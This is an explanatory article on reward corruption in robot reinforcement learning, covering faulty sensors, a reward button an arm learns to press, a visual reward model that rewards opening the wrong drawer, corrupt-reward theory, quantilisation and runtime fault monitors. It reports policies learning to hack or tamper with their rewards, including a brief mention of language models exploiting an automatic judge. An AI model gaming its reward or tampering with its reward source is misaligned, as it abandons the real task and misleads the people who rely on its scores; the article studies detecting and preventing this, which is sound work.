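observed reward = C(state, true reward)

In most states, C returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower it returns 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is, so the robot would learn to stay there. This is a thought experiment, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a similar fault inspired by real failures of motion sensors in legged robots. When the simulated body moves fast enough and hits the ground hard enough, the faulty sensor adds a bonus of ten times the contact force, so hard impacts raise the observed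 reward.

Reward tampering means that the robot interferes with the process that produces the reward. The same paper simulates an arm that should reach a target but can also raise its reward by holding its tip in a certain region, as if pressing a button. Random movements almost never revealed this, but once the target happened to lie inside the region, the learning algorithm consistently learned to exploit it.

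The fourth kind is an exploitable classifier or reward model. The cameras work and nobody has altered the reward program, but the network gives a high score to something that is not a success. This kind has the clearest hardware evidence of the four. A robot arm opened the wrong drawer, although its policies had been trained in simulation. The boat race comes from a video game, the shower from a thought experiment and the button from a simulation. These three examples show how a reward could fail on a physical robot, but not how often it does.

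A reward can go wrong because its formula is wrong, because a sensor is broken, or because the robot can press the button that gives the reward. Each of these faults needs a different repair. Attackers can also corrupt a reward on purpose.

### A success classifier as the reward

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a physical Franka arm on four insertion tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its slot in a computer. Each task has its own success classifier, a network that turns images from cameras on the arm's wrist into a number x. A standard formula converts x into a score between 0 and 1:

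score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85, which requires x to exceed about 1.73. Otherwise it is 0, so the robot gets no credit for coming close.

To collect training images, a person steered the arm by remote control and held down a button whenever the part was in place. Images recorded with the button down counted as successes and all others as failures. Each classifier was trained on about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures. The failures deliberately included near misses, such as a half-inserted part or a module at the wrong slot. The classifier was then kept unchanged during policy training.

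The finished policies succeeded in 98–100% of their trials, so a classifier can work well as a reward. But the robot had 20 demonstrations per task and an operator who took over when it went wrong. These may have kept it away from situations that the classifier would have mislabeled. Johannsmeier and Narang do not report how often the classifier labeled a failure as a success.

Even if a classifier rarely mistakes failure for success, those mistakes can account for a large share of the rewards. Suppose an untrained policy makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed. If the classifier accepts all 20 successes and wrongly accepts 1% of the failures, or about ten, then it is 99% accurate but about a third of the rewards go to failed attempts.

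The effect on learning depends on why the classifier accepted those ten failures. If random camera noise caused the mistakes, the policy cannot learn to repeat them, so they slow learning without favoring any particular behavior. But if the module leaned against the slot and hid the gap in all ten, each reward makes leaning more likely, until the robot might lean the module in every attempt. The same classifier would then accept 100% of the failures instead of 1%.

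Leaning can even be worth more than inserting. Johannsmeier and Narang use a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose the attempt ends at the first reward, and leaning takes 40 steps while a proper insertion takes 60. At the start, the reward for leaning is worth 0.30 and the reward for inserting is worth 0.16, so the best policy is to lean.

Wan and colleagues set a higher standard for a reward used in training than for a score that only ranks finished policies. When a score only ranks finished policies, its errors tend to average out because it had no influence on how those policies developed. Training keeps shifting the policy towards whatever scores well, so a single region of wrongly high scores can be enough to make the reward useless.

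A policy can exploit a reward classifier's mistakes only if it can reach the situations where they occur. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes this point about language models, which can also learn from an automatic judge. In one study it covers, 88% of the judge's false positives were empty answers, which any model can produce, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. On a robot, limits on the arm's movement can prevent the policy from exploiting some of the classifier's mistakes. For example, the classifier might wrongly accept a picture of an empty table, but that would do no harm if the arm could not clear the table.

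### A reward model that accepts the wrong drawer

A general visual reward model saves the work of training a classifier for every task. One such model, Robometer, receives eight images of an attempt and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a policy learns from this estimate. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. If the arm failed but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the team counted the attempt as a wrong-object failure.

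The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and produced wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The team trained it further with reinforcement learning in five separate runs, using Robometer's estimate as the only reward. In five control runs, the reward was true task completion, measured as the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm. Each run consisted of 5,040 attempts. The team then tested all the policies under the same 512 starting conditions and classified the results using the simulator's exact record.

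They also trained three policies each with another visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, and with the training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend.

| Reward during training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
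| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training with Robometer, the arm pulled the wrong drawer in about 25% of attempts, almost as often as it succeeded. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed this and concluded that the training worked. Under the true reward, these failures increased by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, so the task and the learning algorithm alone do not explain the problem. Three more runs with each reward confirmed the result. Over all eight runs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true reward (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 11.6).

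The recommended recipe ends an attempt and counts it as a success once Robometer's estimate exceeds 0.6. In a set of recorded attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes, so adding a threshold did not solve the problem.

A second starting policy, tested with a different drawer layout, gave a similar but weaker result. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Training the same policy with a success classifier, built for this one task from 384 labelled attempts, raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. This suggests that the visual reward model caused the increase in those failures, rather than the use of a learned reward in general.

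Finally, the team ran policies from the first experiment on a physical Franka arm and a real cabinet that matched the simulated one, with no further training on the arm. The starting policy made 120 attempts. For each reward, three policies trained with it made 40 attempts each.

| Policy on the physical arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
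| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures. The confidence interval is wide, from 4.2 to 25.0, but the difference was consistent across policies. Each Robometer policy pulled the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 attempts, compared with 3 to 5 for each policy trained on true completion.

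So a bad habit learned from a flawed reward in simulation can carry over to hardware. The experiment does not show what would happen if the arm learned on hardware from the start, but Robometer made the same error on real videos. For the starting policy, it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all attempts.

### Why overall accuracy hid the problem

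Before training, Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but hardly better than guessing when the failures involved the wrong object. Luo and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the starting policy's simulated attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures and 0.539 when they compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

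The two numbers are compatible because wrong-object failures were rare. Of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. In the other 352, the arm usually achieved little, and Robometer told these apart from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The easy cases account for 83% of the weight, which hides the poor result on the hard ones. Training then made the hard cases more common.

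Robometer seems to respond to any opening drawer, regardless of which one it is. When the team changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher.

### Predicting which behaviour will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises the reward but penalises large departures from the starting policy. In the ideal case, the new probability of each possible attempt is

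new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r / β)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to its old behaviour. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace.

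On the drawer task, wrong-object failures can become more common even though they score lower than successes, because they score higher than attempts that do very little. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. In a simplified case where every attempt scores exactly its group's average and β is 0.5, successes grow from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures shrink from 69% to 47%.

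Stronger optimisation can worsen results because the highest scores then matter most. A separate simulated experiment kept the policy's network fixed and trained only the choice among 24 patterns of random noise, which the network turns into movements. In one run, training with Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Training with the true reward instead produced 54 successes.

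The team applied the rule to the drawer results with Robometer only after training, which makes the rule's success there less impressive. They therefore made predictions in advance for a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. This meant that correct stacks had to be compared with wrong-cube stacks, not with all attempts.

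In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The team predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, and they rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the team swapped the cubes or added a clearly different blue cube to the training. They predicted no increase there, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

Engineers can use the same rule as a check before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and compare the reward model's average score for each kind of outcome. If there is no simulator, a person can label the outcomes from videos. The rule predicted the result correctly in all nine of the team's main comparisons, and the team had made seven of those predictions in advance. But the check covers only failures that engineers think to label and that the starting policy already produces,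 so it would not catch a trick that first appears during training.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, their program moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its original position, then renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the arm has pulled out the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer where it started, so the arm gets no credit for moving it.

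Repairing the reward lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Three policies trained with the repaired reward succeeded 14.1 points more often, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about as much as under the true reward. On the physical arm, these policies pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts and succeeded in 18.3%. In the stacking arrangement with the worst problem, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks.

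Moving the objects back produced the benefit, since re-rendering the images without moving them did not help. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Training more gently slowed the growth of wrong-object failures but did not stop it.

The repair needs a simulator that can reposition objects after the attempt. A robot that learns on hardware would instead need software that can edit its camera images convincingly. The repair also doesn't correct mistakes about the named object. If the reward model counted a half-open middle drawer as a success, the new images would show the same half-open drawer.

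### Exploited rewards and rewards too weak to teach

A stricter reward model is harder to exploit, but it may also give too little reward to a robot that has just started learning. *SOLE-R1*, a video model that supplies a robot's only reward, shows both effects. At each step, it writes a description of what has changed and estimates the robot's progress from −100 to 100. In tests on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical robot, the robots started with random movements and no demonstrations. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with *SOLE-R1*, compared with seven when GPT-5 supplied the reward and five with Gemini.

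The team measured perceived success as the highest progress the reward model reported. When GPT-5 and Gemini served as reward models, most failures came from reward hacking, with high perceived success but low true success. The new reward model usually detected that the robot was failing, but its signal was too weak for the robot to learn from.

The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand, from simulation and hardware combined, and sorted the failures by their main cause:

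| Main cause of failure | *SOLE-R1* | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief event, such as a first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Was misled by signs of success, such as closeness | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

When the gripper blocks the wrist camera, the images may not show whether the robot is holding the object. If the reward model scores these images as a grasp, the robot can get reward by blocking the camera. *SOLE-R1* tends to give them a low score, which removes that incentive but can leave a real grasp unrewarded. Some robots hovered near the object or kept tapping a handle when good and bad attempts received the same reward.

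Setting the threshold of a success classifier involves the same choice. If Johannsmeier and Narang had raised theirs from 0.85 to 0.99, the classifier would have rejected more near misses but probably also some correct insertions. The robot might then have received no reward early in training, when successes are rare.

Better training data can ease the trade-off. In *SOLE-R1*, reward hacking increased substantially with a version trained only on expert demonstrations and reversed clips. This version had never seen real failed attempts, so it gave high scores to a gripper that was merely close to its target. Leaving out general exercises in spatial reasoning also increased hacking. Leaving out the written descriptions instead made the rewards flatter and noisier, and more robots failed for lack of a useful signal.

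Robots that learned from Robometer in this comparison almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks. This seems to conflict with the results on the drawer task, where Luo and colleagues saw the success rate rise with the same reward model. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. The drawer policy already succeeded in about one attempt in six, so Robometer had successes to reward, whereas a robot that moves at random may never succeed. The team also trained only once per task on the physical robots, so those results are less certain than the ones from simulation.

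### Rescoring behaviour with other reward models

A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model may not be able to exploit a different one, and Wan and colleagues propose a test based on this. Engineers save copies of the policy at several points during training, collect the attempts that the training reward model accepted, and check them with several other reward models that the policy never trained on. If these models reject a growing share of the attempts as training continues, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training reward model rather than to do the task.

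The team also suggests comparing how much the scores improve between the first and last copies:

confirmed share of the gain = gain in the panel's score / gain in the training score

Suppose the training score rises from 0.30 to 0.80, while the panel's score rises from 0.32 to 0.42. The panel then confirms 0.10 / 0.50, or a fifth, of the gain. A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. The ratio is unstable when the training score has barely changed, so engineers should report both gains as well.

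Wan and colleagues report that nobody in robotics had yet tested a learned reward model this way, although the necessary simulators and training programs were available. Developers instead report how well their own models resist hacking, which makes the results hard to compare.

The test can only reveal mistakes that the panel does not share. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave the correct and wrong drawers the same average score of 0.95, so a panel of RoboReward-8B alone would not have exposed the habit that the policies had learned from Robometer. A more useful panel would add a different kind of evidence, such as a sensor on each drawer or a person who checks a sample of the videos.

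## Can a robot learn the right task from a corrupted reward?

Luo and colleagues could repair their drawer reward because a simulator recorded which drawer had moved. A robot that learns on hardware may have only the corrupted reward to learn from. Whether it can still learn the right task depends on what its designers know about the corruption, such as how many states it affects or whether it occurs at random.

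### The corrupt reward model

Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It adds the corruption function C from the shower example to an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and commands, transition probabilities T, and a true reward R between 0 and 1 for each state. C does not change over time. The robot always knows which state it is in, so the model leaves out ordinary sensor errors. This kind of corruption is harder to handle than random noise, which averages out over many visits, because a corrupt state returns the same wrong reward every time.

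Regret measures how far the robot falls short: it is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the robot's policy collected. The designers do not know which corruption they face, so they consider a class of possible worlds and take the largest regret in it, called the worst-case regret. Regret per step ranges from 0 for a perfect policy to 1 for a policy that earns nothing where the best one earns the maximum.

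### Why more data may not help

Suppose a house robot can either stand in the shower or work in the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. At least two worlds fit these observations:

| World | True reward, shower | True reward, kitchen | Effect of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1 | 0 | None |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 | Swaps 0 and 1 |

The observations are the same in both worlds, whether the robot visits each room once or a million times, so its behaviour must be the same. If it spends 70% of its time in the shower, its true reward averages 0.7 in the honest world and 0.3 in the reversed one. The two averages always add up to 1, so the robot gets 0.5 or less in at least one world, while the best policy for that world gets 1. Choosing the room by coin toss gives 0.5 in both worlds, and no policy has a better worst case.

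Everitt and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. For every policy, starting state and number of steps,

worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class of worlds contains every true reward function and every corruption function. For each world, the class then contains another world with true reward 1 − R and a corruption function that produces the same observations. The proof works for any T, so the result holds even if the robot knows exactly where each command leads.

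Most designers know more than this, because they have checked the reward in at least some states. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning on real robots, but it means that any method with a better guarantee must assume something about the corruption.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself ensure that a robot learns the right task. Suppose at most two of 100 states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the robot can reach any state and stay there. A robot that maximises observed reward can still have a regret of 0.99 per step, and so can one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. After visiting every state, each robot settles in the one that looks best. But it would have observed the same rewards if that state had the lowest true reward and the worst-looking state had the highest, which requires only two corrupt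 states. This is a worst case, and the result does not show how often it would happen.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

The problem is hard partly because the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its reward sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can become solvable if the robot can also learn about a state's reward from other states.

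Suppose the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms is corrupt. If it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, it can rule out only the case where the true rewards are 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The true rewards could still be 1 and 0, 0 and 0 (if the shower is corrupt), or 1 and 1 (if the kitchen is). Now suppose that in each room the robot receives scores for both rooms, and that both times the shower scores 1 and the kitchen 0. These scores must be right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

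Let q be the maximum number of corrupt states. The robot can learn the entire true reward function if it can reach every state and can get each state's score either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three sources are enough, because at most one can be wrong and the other two will agree on the correct score.

The theorem guarantees success in a finite time, but that time may be too long to be practical. In the proof, the robot wanders at random, which gives an upper bound of 4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of commands, |S| is the number of states, and D is the average time the best route takes between the two most distant states. For 100 states, four commands and D = 5, this is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or 13,000 years at 50 commands a second. A planned tour of the states would be far quicker.

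For a real robot, the safe state could be a laboratory where a person reviews recordings of the robot's work. The robot may not learn enough from watching a person do the task, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of states they can soon reach.

The guarantee also applies only when corruption depends on where the robot receives a score, not on which state the score describes. A wet sensor meets this condition, but a reward model that confuses two drawers does not, because it would make the same mistake when scoring the recording in the laboratory. Several copies of the model would all make this mistake, so a vote among them would not correct it.

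### Quantilisation

A robot with no other source of scores can still avoid relying on the single state that looks best. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the robot picks at random among the states that look good enough. In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

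The guarantee needs at most q corrupt states among n, and a robot that can reach any state and stay in it. Good states must also be common. For any threshold δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states must have a true reward of δ or more, so at least half the states must have a reward of 0.5 or more. The list then has at least (1 − δ)n entries, and the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q / ((1 − δ)n). Any other pick earns at least δ per step. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

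regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With one corrupt state in 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the list has at least ten states. The agent picks an uncorrupted state with a probability of at least 0.9, and such a state earns it at least 0.9 per step, so its expected reward is at least 0.81 and its regret at most 0.19. With two corrupt states in 100, the bound on regret is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the two agents above.

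The usual random exploration does not give this protection. If 99 commands lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, a robot that picks commands at random will nearly always end up in the shower. A quantiliser picks at random between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of choosing the kitchen.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. For comparison, they used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each command in each state. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs.

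| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisation at three thresholds | Expected from an even choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all admitted the goal tiles and the corrupt tile but no empty tiles, so it should not have mattered which one was used. With two or four goal tiles, the results were close to what an even choice among the admitted tiles would give. With one goal tile, they were lower, possibly because the agent often chose before finding it.

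The regret bound is an average over the random choice. A robot that picks the corrupt state stays there and earns nothing, so an owner of 100 such robots might accept this risk more readily than an owner of one.

Many robot tasks also have too few good states. When an arm inserts a memory module, nearly every position earns no reward. A walking robot cannot collect its reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among whole policies, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

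### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

If the true reward changes gradually from state to state, a sudden jump suggests corruption. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this idea into a detection rule. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states x and y, chosen so that the true reward never changes by more than that distance:

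|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than this limit. The program sorts the states by number of conflicts. Starting with the state that has the most, it marks each state as corrupt if it still conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first one that doesn't. This finds exactly the corrupt states if every corrupt state has more conflicts with uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state has in total. During training, the program replaces each marked reward with the lowest value consistent with the rewards of the uncorrupted states.

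The team tested the rule in two simulated grids of 25 tiles. The learning algorithm was PPO, a common method for training neural-network policies. The true reward was 10 at the goal in one corner and fell step by step to 6 along the two far edges. In the first grid, two other corners showed 11 instead of 6. One of them was next to a tile with a reward of 7. The rewards of these two tiles could differ by at most 1, so the program marked the corner and replaced 11 with 6.

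| Reward used by PPO | True score in both grids | Episodes, first grid | Episodes, second grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
| Corrupted, with detection | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |
| True | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |

Detection restored the full score but took about twice as many episodes as training on the true reward. The team's proof that the learned policy is optimal requires a best route that avoids all corrupt states. The second grid did not meet this condition, because its best routes to the goal crossed corrupt tiles, but the method still worked. Both grids suited the method unusually well, because the designers knew how fast the true reward could change and the corruption was a sharp spike.

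The rule would fail when a memory module clicks into its slot. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the module is seated and 0 at 20 other positions, spaced 0.5 mm apart, and the designers allow the reward to change by at most 0.1 per millimetre. The seated position then conflicts with 19 of the others, while each of those conflicts only with the seated position. The program therefore marks the seated position's correct reward as corrupt and replaces it with −0.05.

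Allowing faster changes would keep the real success, but it would also accept a false success half a millimetre away. The rule also cannot detect corruption that increases gradually over a wide area, such as a reward camera that overestimates progress more and more as the light fades across a room.

### Testing an experience before learning from it

A robot that has already learned something about its task can use that knowledge to check new rewards. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* applies this idea to single experiences, each made up of a state, a command, the observed reward and the next state. The agent has a reward model trained on the rewards observed so far, and a value function that estimates the reward still to come. It checks each new experience before adding it to the training data:

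1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it keeps the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores their behaviour with its current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the test.
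4. It keeps the experience if the copy trained with it scores at least as high. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

One test used the simulated arm with the reward button, which gives 50 points once the arm's tip has stayed in place for 15 steps. The copy trained with the bonus learned to wait there. The current reward model predicted reward mainly from the distance to the target, so it gave this behaviour a low score, and the agent discarded the experience. In another test, an unexpected bonus did not interfere with the task, and the agent correctly kept it.

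Each copy needs many updates (10,000 for the simulated robots). Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking. By the time the policy changes, the value function already overestimates the exploit's value, so the exploit scores well in the comparison.

The method guarantees that if the scores of both copies are within ε of their true returns, the agent rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. But small errors in the reward model can add up to a large ε. With a discount factor of 0.99 and test runs of 1,000 steps, an error of 0.1 per step can put the score off by 10 points. The agent is then sure to reject a harmful experience only if it would lower the true return by more than 20 points.

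The team tested the method on four grid tasks and three simulated robot bodies, with ten runs each. In all seven tasks, agents trained with the method reached final true performance comparable to that of agents trained on the true reward, but the same learning algorithms without the check learned to exploit the corrupted rewards.

One task combines a simulated four-legged body called Ant with the faulty motion sensor that rewards hard impacts. The bonus requires a total contact force above 400 and a forward speed above 3.5, in the simulator's units. One such step adds over 4,000 points, roughly the top of the paper's scale for the true score of an entire episode. The ordinary learner, TD3, pursued the bonus and ended with a lower true score than an agent trained without it. With the check, the true score closely followed that of the agent trained on the true reward. The paper shows these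 scores as curves, without exact final values.

Much of the benefit may come from the early reward model. In a simpler baseline, the team trained the reward model before any exploit occurred, froze it, and used its predictions in place of the observed reward, without checking any experiences. This baseline matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including Ant. On Ant, three of the baseline's ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward, compared with two of ten for the full method.

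The check clearly improved results in a grid task where a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, although the true objective always counts the penalty. With the frozen reward model alone, nine of ten runs scored below the worst run trained on the true reward. The full method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

Both approaches depend on sound early experience. For the grid tasks, the team collected this experience in versions without the exploit. The simulated robots began with random movements, which rarely triggered their bonuses. In one grid task, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, but without that training the method did no better than the ordinary learner. The method also became less reliable when the grid looked different from the safe version.

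If a physical robot's motion sensor already gives a bonus for hard landings during the first week, the reward model learns that bonus as normal, and the check then accepts hard landings. The boat race has the same problem because hitting targets earns points from the start.

The check would also be slow on hardware. Checking one suspicious experience for Ant takes 100 test runs of up to 1,000 steps for each of two copies. At 50 commands a second, the full 200,000 steps would take more than an hour. A real robot would therefore need a good simulator or a learned model of its environment. The tests used the true simulated dynamics, except for one grid task in which a learned model worked equally well. Even in simulation, the check made training the three robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

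### Random errors and a limited share of bad samples

Some reward faults occur at random instead of giving the same wrong value each time the robot is in the same state. If designers know how often each error occurs, they can correct for the errors on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) does this with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of observing each reward for each true reward.

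Suppose a success classifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, at random. The designers replace each observed 1 with a, and each observed 0 with b, chosen so that the average is right in both cases:

0.8a + 0.2b = 1 for a real success

0.1a + 0.9b = 0 for a real failure

The solution is a ≈ 1.29 and b ≈ −0.14. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors average out over many attempts, so more data helps. On a real robot, the guarantee holds only if the error rates are the same in every state. Otherwise, the correction can make an exploit more attractive. For example, if the classifier always accepts a module that leans against its slot, leaning earns 1.29 every time, while a real insertion earns 1 on average.

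Other methods need to know only how common the errors are, not what they look like. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that corrupting even a small share of rewards can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning, because an average has no protection against extreme values. If 95 of 100 rewards for a command are 1 and five are 1,000, the average is about 51. A trimmed mean replaces values beyond chosen cut-offs with the cut-off values before averaging. If the cut-offs are the 10th and 90th values in order of size, the trimmed mean is 1.

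*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) extends this approach to a robot that learns from one continuous stream of experience. Each reward has probability ε of being corrupt, whatever the state, and a corrupt reward can take any value. Part of the error in the learned values shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. The rest is proportional to √ε and remains however long the robot trains. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε.

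If a loose cable corrupts one in 100 of a robot's rewards, √ε is 0.1. Halving the remaining error requires reducing the faults to one in 400, so repairing the cable would help more than further training.

The algorithm's upper bound was looser than this limit when the robot rarely tried some commands. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this weakness by collecting a batch of samples before each update. Its algorithm also tolerates random false readings of the next state, a sensor error that the corrupt reward model leaves out. However, the trimmed mean it uses for rewards requires a corruption rate below about 8%. The analysis also assumes a separate table entry for every command in every state, whereas most robots use neural networks because their joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

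The effect of a 1% fault rate therefore depends on where the faults occur. If a loose cable corrupts 1% of the rewards in every state, the other 99% are correct, and trimming approximately recovers the right value. If the shower is one state in 100 and always gives the maximum reward, every sample from the shower is wrong, and trimming has no correct samples to keep. The overall share of corrupted samples may be 1% while the robot explores, but it approaches 100% as the robot learns to stay in the shower.

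## How can a monitor notice an error while the robot is running?

A robot with a frozen policy usually receives no reward, so a monitor can't rely on a falling score to detect errors. It has to look for signs of them in the sensor readings, the commands or the policy's own computations.

### From a prediction to an alarm

The simplest monitors contain a model of the healthy robot. At each step, the model predicts the next measurement from the latest measurements and the command. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. It is rarely exactly zero, even on a healthy robot, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect.

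A single large residual may be noise, and a small fault may never produce a large one. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, therefore adds up the evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k)

Here r_t is the residual at step t and k is a fixed allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. When the robot has no fault, the residuals average about zero, so the allowance keeps bringing the sum back down. A fault that raises the average residual above k makes the sum grow until it crosses h. Engineers often set k to half the shift they want to detect, and run a second sum with the residuals' signs reversed to detect shifts in the other direction.

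Suppose the residual is how many degrees a knee lags behind its predicted angle, with k = 1.5 and h = 4. The knee's motor weakens just before the fifth reading.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual | 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading, which is less than 0.1 s after the fault if the robot takes 50 readings a second. The third reading, taken before the fault, had a residual of 3, and no residual after the fault is larger. A threshold on single readings would therefore have either missed the fault or raised a false alarm at the third reading. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays warnings.

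The same rule catches the drifting sensor on the cart that should stay 1.00 m from a wall. The reading stays at 1.02 m while the cart moves 1 cm closer between readings, so the model predicts 1.01 m and every residual is 1 cm. With k = 0.5 cm and h = 4 cm, the alarm goes off after nine readings, or 0.9 s, while the cart takes about 10 s to reach the wall. A constant bias is harder to catch because, once it is present, the readings change exactly as predicted and the residual is zero. To detect it, the monitor needs a second distance sensor for comparison. Look-ahead and reward errors leave no residual, because the robot moves just as the model predicts.

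### A detector for missing legs

The model of the healthy robot can also be a neural network. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder compresses four measurements from one leg (position, speed and two motor currents) into two numbers. They trained it only on data from a healthy four-legged robot, so it reconstructs healthy data well and data from a damaged robot badly. The reconstruction error is used as the residual. The threshold is the average error on the training data plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The team chose the multiple by trial, giving detecting faults priority over avoiding false alarms.

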